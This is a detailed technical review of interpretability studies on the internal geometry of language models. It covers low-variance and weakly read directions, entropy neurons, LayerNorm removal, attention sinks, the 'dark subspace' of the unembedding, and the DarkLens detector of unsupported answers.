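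Some of the damage comes from later layers receiving unfamiliar inputs. The standard method recomputes the components at each layer after cutting the earlier ones. Moriello and colleagues also computed them all once, on the uncut model. With 35% removed, Llama-3.1-8B had a perplexity of 57.19 under this method, compared with 27.02 under the standard one. Both methods deleted the same number of directions, so a count of directions or a percentage of the original variance is not enough to predict the damage.

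They then kept a single model that works at several widths, and adjusted the value matrices in its attention layers to keep their outputs close to the full model's. In Llama-3.2-1B with 30% removed, this lowered perplexity from 23.31 to 20.41. The adjusted matrices receive only the remaining components, so part of the lost performance must have been recoverable from those. In Qwen3-1.7B, the same adjustment raised perplexity from 25.12 to 26.68.

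These figures are limited evidence about low-variance directions. Deleting a coordinate sets it to zero, and the method minimises an error that includes the mean, so it ranks directions by energy rather than variance. Low energy guarantees low variance, but some low-variance directions are kept because they have a large constant value. Computing the components and testing the model on the same kind of text also favours the method. A direction that encodes another language, for example, would have low energy on that text, and deleting it would barely change the measured perplexity. Perplexity also does not show whether the model's confidence became less accurate.

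### Removing the top components

Deleting the largest components tests the opposite claim, that high variance means high importance. *Spectral Insights into Data-Oblivious Critical Layers in Large Language Models* did this in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat with multiple-choice questions. The PCA used the hidden state of each question's last token, so it ranked directions by how much these states vary along them between questions. Subtracting a component's centred part set the coordinate along that component to its mean, as in the formula above.

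Removing the top component at layer 12 stripped the usual response format, including openings such as "Sure! Here is the response", but 87% of answers kept their meaning. Removing the top three made the model discuss each option in turn before choosing. Extending the deletion to the top ten changed little except the wording, and removing more than ten gradually degraded the reasoning. The same deletions at layers 6 and 20 did not affect the final answers.

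The largest component thus had a visible effect, but mainly on something other than the content of the answer. It would rank high by total change in output but might rank near the bottom by its effect on correctness. This evidence is thin because the results for three and ten components come from a case study that did not delete small components for comparison. The study also reports that the largest eigenvalues are nearly identical, so PCA cannot reliably separate the corresponding components.

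### Ranking directions around the predicted token

Guda (2026), in *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams*, starts from the model's prediction instead of from variance alone. The study covers 18 models with 7 to 120 billion parameters, and divides each hidden state into four perpendicular parts:

1. Take the hidden state at the last token of each prompt, and find its component along the unembedding row of the token that the model predicts next. This is P.
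2. Subtract P and run a PCA across prompts. The top components, between 2 and 12 of them, span D.
3. Subtract D as well and repeat. The next 4 to 16 components span S.
4. Call the rest F. It covers about 99% of the dimensions or more.

Guda describes D and S as "close" to the prediction based on their rank by variance after P is removed, though both are perpendicular to P by construction. Removing one direction per prompt probably removes little variance, so D and S may differ little from ordinary top components. Guda acknowledges that the study did not repeat the analysis with another token's direction or a random direction in place of P.

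F is also an unusual low-variance space because it may have very high energy overall. The largest prompt set has 224 prompts, which can vary along at most 223 directions, so in a model with 4,096 dimensions, most of F shows no variation between prompts. But PCA subtracts the mean before choosing D and S, so most of the average hidden state probably ends up in F.

Prompts from the same group tended to be less similar in F than prompts from different groups. This suggests that F holds information about the type of prompt, but simple arithmetic could also produce the result. If D and S capture the differences between group averages, the remainders within each group must sum to about zero. The average cosine between n of these remainders is about −1/(n − 1), while the average between groups is near zero. For groups of 16, 8 and 4 prompts, this gives −0.07, −0.14 and −0.33. Guda's reported effect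 sizes for the leading directions of F grow in the same order, from 0.15 to 0.25 to 0.44, although the paper attributes the increase to the diversity of the prompts.

### Is 84° nearly orthogonal?

Guda also measured the angle between the predicted token's direction and the principal components. Averaged over layers and the ten instruction-tuned models, the angle was 83.8° for short questions with one-word answers, 86.7° for story openings and 85.8° for a mixed set. Guda calls the predicted token's direction nearly orthogonal to the components, and proposes that models keep their largest variation away from the prediction so that the variation does not interfere with it.

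In high dimensions, 84° is a fairly strong alignment, because two random directions in 4,096 dimensions are 89.3° apart on average. The squared cosine of the angle gives the share of one direction's squared length that lies along the other. For random pairs, this share averages 1/4,096, or 0.024%. It is 14 times as large at 86.7° (0.33%) and 48 times as large at 83.8° (1.2%). If these are angles to single components, the predicted token's direction is much more aligned with those components than chance would produce.

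However, the paper does not define its "mean principal angle", and the comparison changes if the term means the angle to a whole subspace. A random direction makes an angle of about 87° with a 12-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional space. The result for story openings would then be at chance, while the result for short questions would still be above it. Neither reading supports the idea that models steer variation away from the prediction, which would require angles closer to 90° than chance would give.

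The alignment is also strongest at the final layer, where the output layer reads the stream. The angle there falls to about 73° for short questions, which gives a squared cosine of 8.5%. Even a component at a right angle could still affect the output, because the unembedding also has a row for every competing token.

### Scrambling the four parts

Guda then disturbed each part of the hidden state once, about an eighth of the way through the network, and measured the change in the next-token probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when nothing changes.

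| Disturbance | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|
| Shuffle F's coordinates and flip random signs | 2.846 |
| Rotate D at random | 0.052 |
| Halve F | 0.047 |
| Rotate S at random | 0.038 |
| Halve D | 0.010 |
| Halve S | 0.005 |
| Halve P | 0.001 |

F matters most in total, which is unsurprising for a space with thousands of dimensions. Guda also concludes from the 60-fold gap between shuffling F and halving it that F's direction matters much more than its size, but shuffling is the larger change. It leaves F at roughly a right angle to its original direction, so it moves the hidden state by about 1.4 times F's length, whereas halving moves it by 0.5 times. If the harm grows with the square of the distance moved, this difference alone would make shuffling eight times as harmful.

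Normalisation probably explains much of the rest. F makes up most of the hidden state, so halving it nearly halves the whole vector, and the next normalisation layer undoes that. Normalisation doesn't undo shuffling, which also scrambles the average hidden state, so we can't infer from the result how much the small variations within F matter. Shuffling only each prompt's deviation from the mean would be a better test.

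A single rotation turned D by just over 100°, but the effect faded quickly. By the second-to-last layer, D was within 2° of its normal direction in the seven models without mixture-of-experts layers (which send each token through only some of their MLPs). Guda interprets this as repair by later layers. Growth of the residual stream could also contribute, because a fixed error shrinks relative to a component that keeps growing.

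In the next experiment, Guda applied a fixed random rotation at every generated token, about 70% of the way through the network, to prevent recovery. The ten instruction-tuned models continued 80 story openings, and Guda compared these continuations with undisturbed ones.

| Rotated subspace | Dimensions | Essentially the same | Same kind, other content | Different kind of response | Incoherent |
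|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 12 | 1.7% | 49.9% | 42.3% | 6.1% |
| S | 16 | 10.1% | 77.1% | 8.8% | 4.0% |
| Largest components of F | 33–51 | 12.2% | 72.3% | 6.5% | 9.0% |
| Random | 12 | 67.2% | 29.2% | 1.5% | 2.1% |

With D rotated, a model might comment on the story or offer writing advice instead of continuing it. Rotating D changed the first generated token in 64% of cases, compared with 28% for S and 23% for the largest components of F. On average, the text first diverged after 1.2 tokens with D rotated, 5.6 with S and 6.5 with the components of F. The percentages in the first row cover only the 577 outputs that were classified. Out of all 800, rotating D produced a different kind of response in 30.5%.

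Guda takes the timing to mean that D sets the framing of a response and S its later course. A simpler explanation is that rotating D disturbs the hidden state more. A random rotation moves a component by about 1.4 times its length, and D contains the directions that vary most between prompts. A random 12-dimensional subspace of 4,096 dimensions holds only 0.3% of the squared length on average. The order of the damage is then roughly what the deletion formula predicts, with more damage from disturbing directions of higher variance. Showing that D has a special role would require rotating S further, or D less, until both rotations moved the hidden state by the same distance.

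The results do show that components well below the top of the ranking affect the text. The F components in the third row rank below D and S, and rotating them changed the content of most responses but usually left the responses coherent. However, these are the largest components in F, so the results provide little evidence about the thousands of directions below them.

The most damaging directions to disturb were those along which F varies over time rather than between prompts. Guda ran a PCA on how F changes from one generated token to the next. Rotating the top 64 components (10 in Mistral 7B) made 92.3% of outputs incoherent. Replacing F with its value from the previous token changed the text on every prompt, no later than the second generated token. This is expected, since F includes nearly everything the model has computed about the current token.

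A PCA on the last tokens of different prompts had left these directions out of D and S, although rotating them destroys the text. They have low variance only in that sample. Across generated tokens they have the highest variance in F, so here too the damage came from disturbing high-variance directions, when variance is measured on those tokens.

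## Neurons that control confidence through the final normalisation

A few neurons in the last MLP of a language model change how confident its prediction is, but rarely change which token gets the highest probability. Gurnee and colleagues studied these neurons in GPT-2 and named them entropy neurons, because entropy measures how spread out the predicted probabilities are. The neurons write along directions that have little direct effect on the logits through the unembedding. This makes the hidden state longer, so the final normalisation shrinks its other components.

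### A vector that changes only the scale

The final hidden state is the sum of two perpendicular parts, a visible part that the unembedding turns into logits and an invisible part that it maps to zero. Suppose the visible part has length 3, the invisible part is zero, and the leading token's logit is 2 higher than that of its only rival. The leading token's probability is then 1/(1 + e⁻²) ≈ 0.88.

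A neuron now adds an invisible vector of length 4. The hidden state's length becomes √(9 + 16) = 5, so the visible part reaches the unembedding at 3/5 of its former size. The gap between the logits falls to 1.2 and the leading token's probability to 0.77.

| Length of the invisible part | Total length | Scale of the logits | Logit gap | Top probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.88 |
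| 1 | 3.16 | 0.95 | 1.90 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 3.61 | 0.83 | 1.66 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 4.24 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 5.00 | 0.60 | 1.20 | 0.77 |

This has the same effect as raising the softmax temperature, the number that divides all logits, from 1 to 1.67. It cannot change the order of the tokens in a model with RMSNorm. In a model with LayerNorm, the learned shift β adds fixed logits after the division, and these do not shrink, so tokens with similar logits can change order.

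The neuron can also make the model more confident. If the hidden state already has an invisible part, writing in the opposite direction shortens the hidden state and enlarges the logits.

Lowering confidence hedges against a wrong prediction. In the example, reducing the leading token's probability from 0.88 to 0.77 raises the loss by 0.14 nats when that token is right and lowers it by 0.66 nats when it is wrong, so the average loss falls if the token is right less than 83% of the time.

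### Finding the neurons

Katz and Belinkov noticed neurons in GPT-2 with large output weights and little apparent effect on the logits, and speculated that these neurons add a constant bias. Stolfo and colleagues searched the last layer of GPT-2 Small for such neurons. For each neuron, they computed the cosine similarity between its output weights and every token's unembedding row, then measured the variance across the vocabulary. A low variance means that the neuron moves all logits by about the same amount, which does not change the softmax output. Six neurons had both a low variance and large output weights. Weight decay tends to shrink weights that do not reduce the loss, so these neurons were probably useful.

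To find out how, they replaced each neuron's activation with its average and measured the absolute change in loss over 25,600 tokens, which is the total effect. They then repeated the replacement with the final LayerNorm's divisor held at its original value, which leaves only the direct effect on the logits. For 100 randomly chosen neurons, the two effects were about the same. For the entropy neurons, the direct effect was much smaller than the total effect, and in some cases only a small fraction of it.

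The quantity 1 − direct/total was about 80% for entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in the Pythia models and Gemma 2B. It is not strictly the share of the effect that comes from rescaling, because the direct and total effects are both averages of absolute values. If the direct route lowers the loss on a token by 0.01 and the rescaling raises it by 0.03, the total effect is 0.02 and the formula gives 50%, although the rescaling had three times the effect of the direct route. Still, the lower values in Pythia and Gemma suggest that many of their entropy neurons also act on the logits directly.

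The neurons' output weights explain the small direct effect. All six neurons in GPT-2 Small write almost entirely along the dozen or so directions where the unembedding's singular values are close to zero. When a neuron's output weights lay more fully within the 12 directions with the smallest singular values, a larger share of its effect came through LayerNorm. Stolfo and colleagues found the same pattern in LLaMA2 7B, using the 40 directions with the smallest singular values.

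Training surprisingly leaves directions unread even though the stream has few to spare. Dropout may be one cause, since it favours redundant coding. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differed only in dropout. The version with dropout had lower singular values, especially for the last ten or so. They did not test whether it also had stronger entropy neurons.

### Repeated text

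When a passage repeats, a model can copy the next token from the first occurrence, so it becomes very confident. Stolfo and colleagues repeated 100-token passages and tracked the six neurons in GPT-2 Small. Four of them changed their activation substantially during the second copy. The researchers prevented one of the four, neuron 2378, from rising above its average activation in the first copy. Entropy fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been reducing the model's confidence. However, entropy is already low in repeated text, so a large percentage can be a small absolute change. In natural text with repeated six-token phrases, entropy fell by up to 20%.

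The six neurons do not all affect entropy in the same direction. Limiting neurons 584 and 2123 in the same way slightly raised entropy. Neuron 2870 fires strongly only at the start of a repetition, when the context gives less evidence that copying will predict the next token correctly. After "Mr. Smith", for example, a second "Mr." may introduce someone else.

On ordinary text, neuron 2378 acted as a hedge, slightly raising the loss where the model was right and preventing large losses where it was confidently wrong. The strongest entropy neuron in LLaMA2 7B behaved similarly.

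Earlier layers supply the information that text is repeating. Induction heads are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. When Stolfo and colleagues forced the main induction head to attend only to the first token, neuron 2378's average activation fell from about 9 to 4. When they replaced the head's output with its average output during repetition, the activation stayed at about 8. The neuron therefore responds mostly to a general sign of repetition and much less to which token the head is copying. For five of the six neurons, later attention and MLP layers appear to pass this signal on.

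An entropy neuron thus writes to a different direction from those that supply its information. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) makes a related distinction, describing this work as evidence about calibration at the output rather than about how a model computes its confidence while answering.

### Removing the normalisation

If entropy neurons act through the final normalisation, they should have no effect in a model without it. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (2024) made such a model from GPT-2 Small by training it further on 500 million tokens. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, did the same for all four sizes of GPT-2. They removed the normalisation layers one at a time, ending with the final one, by replacing the standard deviation that LayerNorm computes for each token with a fixed average.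 An added penalty kept the standard deviations similar across tokens. As a control, they gave each model the same amount of further training with its LayerNorm intact.

| GPT-2 model | Original loss | Further training, with LayerNorm | Further training, without LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 3.101 | 3.013 | 3.080 |
| Medium | 2.815 | 2.739 | 2.764 |
| Large | 2.662 | 2.624 | 2.638 |
| XL | 2.557 | 2.480 | 2.505 |

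Removing LayerNorm increased the loss on this web text by between 0.014 and 0.067 nats, and longer training did not eliminate the increase. On a different collection of text, GPT-2 XL without LayerNorm had an average loss of 130 because of three texts with unusual combinations of characters, where the loss on some tokens exceeded a million. The final LayerNorm prevents losses this large because it limits how large any logit can be.

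Baroni and colleagues then replaced the activations of the three strongest entropy neurons in GPT-2 Medium with their averages. In the original model, entropy fell by over 3% while the loss changed by only 0.1%. The effect was weaker in the control and absent in the model without LayerNorm. In that model, the neurons still had large output weights and still wrote mostly along the weakly read directions. They lacked only the route to the logits, which is strong evidence that they depend on LayerNorm.

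The neurons may still be important despite the small change in loss, because training should already have brought average confidence close to its best value, and larger increases and decreases in loss on individual tokens can cancel out.

GPT-2 Medium became more confident without LayerNorm. Its entropy fell from 2.86 to 2.53 nats, and its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy, rose from 0.019 to 0.034. The three entropy neurons probably explain only a minor part of the change, since 3% of 2.86 is about 0.09 nats. Some of the change may also come from the further training, because the comparison is with the original model.

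Results for the other sizes also suggest additional causes:

- In GPT-2 Small, disabling the top three neurons in the control gave about the same entropy as removing LayerNorm. A difference in loss of about 0.06 nats remained, which is close to the whole gap between the two models.
- In GPT-2 XL, removing LayerNorm raised the calibration error only from 0.022 to 0.025, and the resulting model was slightly less confident than the control.

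Baroni and colleagues also describe GPT-2 XL as an exception because disabling its top three entropy neurons raised confidence. But a fall in entropy means higher confidence in GPT-2 Medium too, so it is unclear how the two models differed.

GPT-2 models can thus predict text nearly as well without this mechanism, and the largest stays almost as well calibrated. But the models may have learned substitutes during further training, so the experiment does not show how much the original models rely on it. The first version of the paper concluded that LayerNorm "cannot play a substantial role in language modeling". The later conference version, *Small Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, concludes only that LayerNorm is not essential for comparable performance, and its title refers only to small models.

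Some newer designs also avoid the common divisor. *Gated Removal of Normalization in Transformers Enables Stable Training and Efficient Inference* (2026) gradually turns normalisation into a fixed linear map, which engineers can fold into neighbouring weights. Dynamic Tanh instead applies a learned function to each coordinate separately. If either method replaced a model's final normalisation, entropy neurons could not rescale all the logits together.

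### Evidence from newer models

Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2025), in *Context Copying Modulation*, looked for entropy neurons in GPT-2, Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B, Phi-1.5 and Pythia-1.4B. They chose last-layer neurons that had little effect on the variance of the logits and wrote mainly along weakly read directions. In Phi-1.5, 12 of 8,192 neurons qualified. The chosen neurons in Llama-3-8B had smaller output weights than the others, so entropy neurons do not always have large weights. A neuron with small weights can still write a long vector if it activates strongly. Tighidet and colleagues did not measure how much of the effect passes through the normalisation, so these neurons may not all work as they do in GPT-2.

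The researchers tested whether the neurons restrain copying. Each prompt contained a false statement, such as that Paris is the capital of Italy, followed by the start of the same sentence for the model to complete. The model could repeat the false statement, give the answer it had learned in training, or give some other answer. The table shows the percentage of answers that switched to the false statement when the researchers set the entropy neurons to their average activation. The figures in brackets are averages for 100 random sets of neurons.

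| Model | Switched from another answer | Switched from the learned answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.3 (0.4) | 0.0 (1.2) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.0 (0.7) | 0.0 (0.3) |
| Phi-1.5 | 2.5 (0.3) | 0.4 (0.2) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.0 (0.3) | 2.2 (0.6) |
| Llama-3-8B | 6.2 (0.2) | 0.5 (0.9) |

Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying from the context. This holds in four of the five models for prompts where the model had given neither the learned answer nor the false one. The evidence that the neurons favour learned knowledge over the context is much weaker, because in three models fewer learned answers switched than with random neurons.

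The experiment also provides little evidence about confidence. The models always chose the most probable token, and dividing all logits by the same number cannot change that choice in Llama-3-8B or Mistral-7B, which use RMSNorm. The switches in those two models must therefore come from the neurons' direct effects on the logits.

*The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction* (Xu, 2026) reports that the weakly read directions, taken together, have a direct effect on predictions. In Pythia, Llama-3.1 and Qwen3 models, Xu took the 5% of directions that the unembedding reads least and replaced the final hidden state's component along them with its average. Predictions changed substantially even with the scale of the normalisation held fixed. In further tests on web text and code, letting the scale change too increased the effect relative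 to random subspaces by at most 21%. This is compatible with the results for entropy neurons, which researchers select because they have little direct effect. But the weakly read directions are only approximately invisible, and rescaling is not the main way they affect predictions in the newer models.

### Uncertainty that the output layer reads plainly

A model can also become less confident by moving its prediction towards the overall token frequencies, which are a sensible guess when the context gives little information. Stolfo and colleagues found that Pythia 410M's higher-entropy predictions were closer to these frequencies. They looked for last-layer neurons that change the logits in proportion to the logarithm of each token's frequency, and called them token-frequency neurons.

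The test resembled the one for entropy neurons. The researchers replaced a neuron's activation with its average and measured the change in loss, then repeated this while keeping the logits' component along the frequency direction fixed. Keeping it fixed made the effect of some neurons much smaller, by about 60% for the strongest ones in GPT-2 Small and Pythia 1B.

These neurons favour or penalise particular tokens, whereas rescaling treats all tokens alike. Suppose one token is 1,000 times as common as another. Adding a tenth of each token's log frequency to its logit raises the common token's logit by 0.1 × ln 1,000 = 0.69 relative to the rare token's, which doubles the odds of the common token over the rare one. This makes the model less confident if the rare token had the higher logit and more confident if the common one did.

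The effect of a token-frequency neuron depends on the context. Neuron 417 in Pythia 410M usually lowers confidence by suppressing common tokens, apparently because the model otherwise predicts them more often than they occur. In repeated text it raised confidence instead, so limiting its activation increased entropy. This is probably because suppressing common tokens removes the competitors of a rare token that the model is about to copy.

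Another GPT-2-scale model represents uncertainty in a few large coordinates that its output layer reads directly. After 600 training steps, coordinate 275 had by far the largest average value before the unembedding. Making it more negative moves the prediction towards the overall token frequencies, and some neurons in the last MLP write strongly to it. Coordinates 360 and 573 have similar roles. Together the three form an "uncertainty vector", which on its own predicts the token frequencies with a loss of 7.73 nats, close to the minimum of 7.66.

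The choice of coordinate 275 seems to have been an accident of initialisation. The random starting vector for "the", one of the most common tokens, had an extreme value there, and training amplified it. This model's output layer has no bias term, which could store the token frequencies, so models that have one may have less need for such a vector. The result also comes from very early in a single training run.

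The uncertainty vector probably works partly through normalisation as well. If it grows from zero to half the hidden state's squared length while the rest of the state stays the same, normalisation shrinks the rest to 71% of its former size. The model then gives more weight to overall token frequencies and less to evidence from the context.

### Weakly read directions can have high variance

Entropy neurons show that a direction can affect the model's confidence even if the unembedding maps it almost to zero. They are not evidence that low-variance directions can affect confidence, because an invisible vector has to be long to change the length of the hidden state much. If the invisible part in the first example is 0 for half the tokens and 4 for the other half, the variance along its direction is 4. The visible part has a squared length of 9, an average of only 0.012 per direction across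 about 755 directions in GPT-2 Small. PCA would probably rank the invisible direction near the top.

Xu's measurements confirm that weakly read directions can hold a large part of the hidden state. The 5% of directions that the unembedding reads least hold 24% of the normalised state's squared length in Llama-3.1-8B, 47% in Qwen3-1.7B and 69% in Qwen3-8B. These figures measure squared length rather than variance, so they don't show how much the state varies along those directions.

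A direction with little variation has limited influence on the scale, even if it has a large constant value. Suppose the invisible part stays near 4 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and the total length is 5. A typical variation then changes the length by 0.1 × 4/5 = 0.08, or 1.6%, which would change a logit gap of 1.2 by only about 0.02.

Rare events are again an exception, because a neuron that adds an invisible vector of length 4 on one token in a thousand contributes a variance of only about 0.016, close to the average for a visible direction in the example.

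## Experiments on the subspace the output layer barely reads

Entropy neurons sit in the last layer, so what they write along the weakly read directions can affect only the final normalisation. But earlier layers could use the same directions to pass information to one another. Researchers have tested this by deleting, swapping and scaling the hidden state's component along these directions in the middle of the network. The first study concluded that the directions matter mainly for the first token of a text, and a later study concluded that they also help the model use its context.

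### The dark subspace

The unembedding has the singular value decomposition W_U = UΣVᵀ. The dark subspace is the span of the 5% of right singular vectors with the smallest singular values, which is 205 of 4,096 directions in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B. If P is the orthogonal projection onto this subspace, every hidden state h is the sum of a dark component Ph and a perpendicular visible component (I − P)h. The name "dark" comes from *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (Cancedda, 2024), by analogy with dark matter.

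Later layers can still read the dark component through their own matrices. Suppose the unembedding scales a dark direction by 0.01 and an attention head's key matrix scales it by 1. A layer that adds 5 units along this direction directly changes the logits by at most 0.05. But it changes the token's key by 5 units, which may be enough for the head to attend to a different token and copy a different word. The head can then write that word along directions the unembedding reads.

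LLaMA 2's weights allow this kind of communication. Cancedda projected each layer's matrices onto the unembedding's singular vectors and found that some attention heads and MLPs write heavily to the dark subspace.

The 5% boundary is arbitrary, and "dark" is a matter of degree. In the Pythia, Llama-3.1 and Qwen3 models that Xu examined, the singular values decline smoothly across the boundary. The mean squared singular value within the dark band is 31% to 41% of the mean over all directions, so the unembedding reads a typical dark direction about 60% as strongly as an average one. The phrase "barely reads" better describes the last dozen directions in GPT-2 Small.

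### Filters in LLaMA 2

Cancedda divided the singular vectors into 20 equal bands and built filters that keep the first k bands and delete the rest. In each experiment, Cancedda applied a filter to either the output of one MLP or the residual stream after one layer, then measured the loss on 405 English web texts. If the dark band held only noise, deleting it would barely change the loss.

In LLaMA 2 13B, filtering the MLPs in layers 0 and 3 did far more damage than filtering any other MLP. For layer 3, the loss stayed high until the filter let through the last 5% of directions. Filtering the residual stream gave a similar result. Up to about layers 20 to 25, deleting only the directions dark to both the unembedding and the input embedding did more harm than deleting random directions.

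The first token explains this. A head's attention weights must add up to 1, so a head with nothing to contribute must still attend to something. Models learn to direct this unneeded attention to an attention sink, usually the first token. In LLaMA 2 13B, the MLP in layer 3 adds a very long and almost entirely dark vector to that token, and the vector stays there until the last few layers erase it. The 7B model creates its sink vector in layer 1, and the 70B model builds one up in layers 2 and 8.

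An attention sink works only if heads can pick out the token by its key but copy little of its content. In *Which the Eye Fears*, Mukhopadhyay, Saley and colleagues (2026) measured how strongly the weight matrices of four Llama and Qwen models read the coordinates that hold massive activations. They scored each coordinate at the layer where a given matrix reads it least. In terms of squared weights, the typical scores are 28% to 43% of the average coordinate's for value matrices and 69% to 89% for key matrices. Value matrices, which determine what a head copies, therefore read these coordinates much less strongly than key matrices do.

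However, a sink does not need such a large vector. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) shows that changing the normalisation can suppress massive activations without removing the sinks.

### Swapping instead of deleting

To separate the effect of the first token from that of the others, Cancedda replaced the filtered component of each hidden state with the same component from another text, at the same position and layer. LLaMA 2's start token can attend only to itself, so its hidden state is the same in all texts and the swap changes only the later tokens.

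With swapping, the loss no longer dropped suddenly when the filter let the last 5% through. When Cancedda filtered only the first token, the sudden drop returned. Cancedda concluded that the dark subspace's main function is to make the attention sink possible.

The next filter kept the first 14 bands and the last one, the dark band, removing 25% of the directions. Applied after layer 12 of the 13B model, it raised the loss from 2.47 to 2.74 nats and perplexity from 11.8 to 15.5, though Cancedda describes the loss as low. In Llama-2-7B, Moriello and colleagues removed the 20% of components with the least energy from every layer, which raised the loss by only 0.22 nats. The models and texts differ, but the unembedding's singular values may be a worse guide than energy to which directions can be removed from the middle layers.

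The importance of the sink is clearer in samples of generated text. When Cancedda deleted the 10% of directions darkest to both matrices after layer 3, the model produced strings of letters and numbers. Deleting a random 10% made it repeat the same question. When Cancedda deleted 10% but kept the dark band, the model wrote a coherent passage about grizzly bears.

### Copying with the first token untouched

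In *What LLMs Do in the Shadows*, Kuleshova, Volodichev and colleagues (2026) studied what the dark components of later tokens do in Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They left the first token's hidden state unchanged in every experiment.

The first experiment used 128 sequences, each made of 64 random tokens followed by the same 64 tokens. A model can predict the second half only by copying from the first. In four consecutive layers, the researchers replaced each token's dark component with the dark component of the token at the same position in another sequence, then rescaled the hidden state to its original length.

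For comparison, they looked for a band in the middle of the unembedding's spectrum whose swap raised the loss on Wikipedia text by the same amount, to within 0.01 nats. If the dark swap only damaged the model in general, both swaps should harm copying about equally.

In Qwen3-8B, swapping dark components in windows starting at layers 4 to 20 reduced copying accuracy by up to 95%, while the control left copying largely intact. In Llama-3.1-8B, the dark swap also reduced accuracy more than the control did, but the drop was much smaller.

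The number of directions cannot explain the result in layers 8 to 11 and 20 to 23 of Qwen3-8B, because the control band and the dark subspace each had 205 directions there. In layers 16 to 19, by contrast, the control swap needed 3,690 of the 4,096 directions to do as much general damage as the dark swap. Token position is also unlikely to explain the result, because both tokens in each swap came from the same position.

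### Context against memory

The second experiment used ordinary language. In two datasets, NQ-Swap and ConflictQA, each question comes with a passage that contains a false answer. For example, one passage about the film *Crocodile Dundee* names the lead actor as "Gyanendra of Nepal" instead of Paul Hogan. Kuleshova and colleagues counted how often the model gave the passage's answer a higher average probability per token than the answer it had learned in training. Three other datasets test factual recall with yes/no questions and no passage.

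Natural texts differ in length, so in layers 20 to 23 the researchers shuffled the dark components among the tokens of each text instead of swapping them between texts. The table shows the share of examples where the model preferred the target answer, which is the passage's answer in the first two rows and the true answer in the others.

| Dataset | Qwen3-8B, unchanged | Control | Dark | Llama-3.1-8B, unchanged | Control | Dark |
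|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| ConflictQA | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.54 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Cities | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Sports | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| Celebrity | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.95 |

In Qwen3-8B, shuffling the dark components made the model ignore the passage in most NQ-Swap examples but hardly affected factual recall. The effect was weaker in Llama-3.1-8B, though it varied by layer. Shuffling them in layers 16 to 19 lowered Llama's NQ-Swap score from 0.83 to 0.54.

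Shuffling fewer than 205 directions also lowered the NQ-Swap score, so there is no sharp boundary at that number. When the researchers shuffled only the 32, 64 or 128 darkest directions in layers 20 to 23 of Qwen3-8B, the score fell to 0.76, 0.63 and 0.37, respectively.

Kuleshova and colleagues also scored a plausible third answer that appears neither in the passage nor in the model's memory. Shuffling the dark components raised the probability of this answer and of the remembered one almost equally. The model apparently lost access to the passage's answer and favoured plausible answers in general, so the dark subspace does not seem to act as a switch between context and memory.

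This control is less informative than the one in the copying experiment. Matching the general damage in Qwen3-8B required shuffling 2,648 directions, about 65% of the space, which may be why the control harmed factual recall. Shuffling also moves any information about position to the wrong tokens. If the dark subspace carries such information, the model could fail to find the answer even though the answer is stored along visible directions. This problem would show up less in the recall questions, because they are short and have no passage to search.

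### Scaling the dark component

If dark components help the model use its context, making them larger might increase its reliance on the passage. Kuleshova and colleagues replaced each hidden state after the first with

(1 + a) · dark component + (1 − a) · visible component,

and rescaled the result to its original length. Reversing the signs shrinks the dark component instead.

Suppose the dark component has length 3 and the visible one length 4, so the hidden state has length 5. With a = 0.2, the component lengths become 3.6 and 3.2. Rescaling the hidden state back to length 5 changes them to 3.74 and 3.32, so the dark component rises from 60% to 75% of the hidden state's length.

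Enlarging the dark component in layers 20 to 23 made both models follow the passage more often, and shrinking it had the opposite effect. In Llama-3.1-8B the benefit peaked at about a = 0.2 and then declined, probably because larger changes produce unnatural hidden states. Scaling a middle band made little difference in Qwen3-8B, but in Llama-3.1-8B it had the opposite effect to scaling the dark component. This fits the explanation that the dark component drives the effect, because enlarging the middle band shrinks everything else, including the dark component.

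Qwen's flat control result is weak evidence, however, because the operation has less effect on a small component. With a = 0.2, it turns the hidden state by 11.5° in the example above, but by only about 6° if the scaled component holds 5% of the squared length. The experiment also enlarges one component while shrinking the other, so some of the gain might come from weakening remembered facts along visible directions.

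### The dark-norm ratio and DarkLens

The scaling result suggested a simple measure of how much a model relies on its context, the length of the dark component divided by the length of the hidden state:

dark-norm ratio = ‖Ph‖ / ‖h‖.

The ratio is 0.6 in the example, and would average about 0.22 for random vectors with a 5% subspace. Kuleshova and colleagues call it the Dark Matter Ratio and use it in DarkLens, a detector of answers that the source text does not support. DarkLens gives each generated token the score

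(sum of MLP changes) − β · (dark-norm ratio at one layer),

up to a constant weight on the first term, and averages the scores over the answer. To measure an MLP's change, DarkLens applies the unembedding to the hidden state just before and just after the MLP and compares the two resulting token distributions. A large change suggests that the model is drawing on stored knowledge. A high score therefore means much stored knowledge and little context.

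The table compares DarkLens with MaxProb, a score based on the model's own output probabilities, and with the best of the 11 other methods tested. The figures are AUROCs, where 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| Task | Model | DarkLens | MaxProb | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering (MS MARCO) | Mistral-7B | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| | Llama-2-7B | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| | Llama-2-13B | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.70 |
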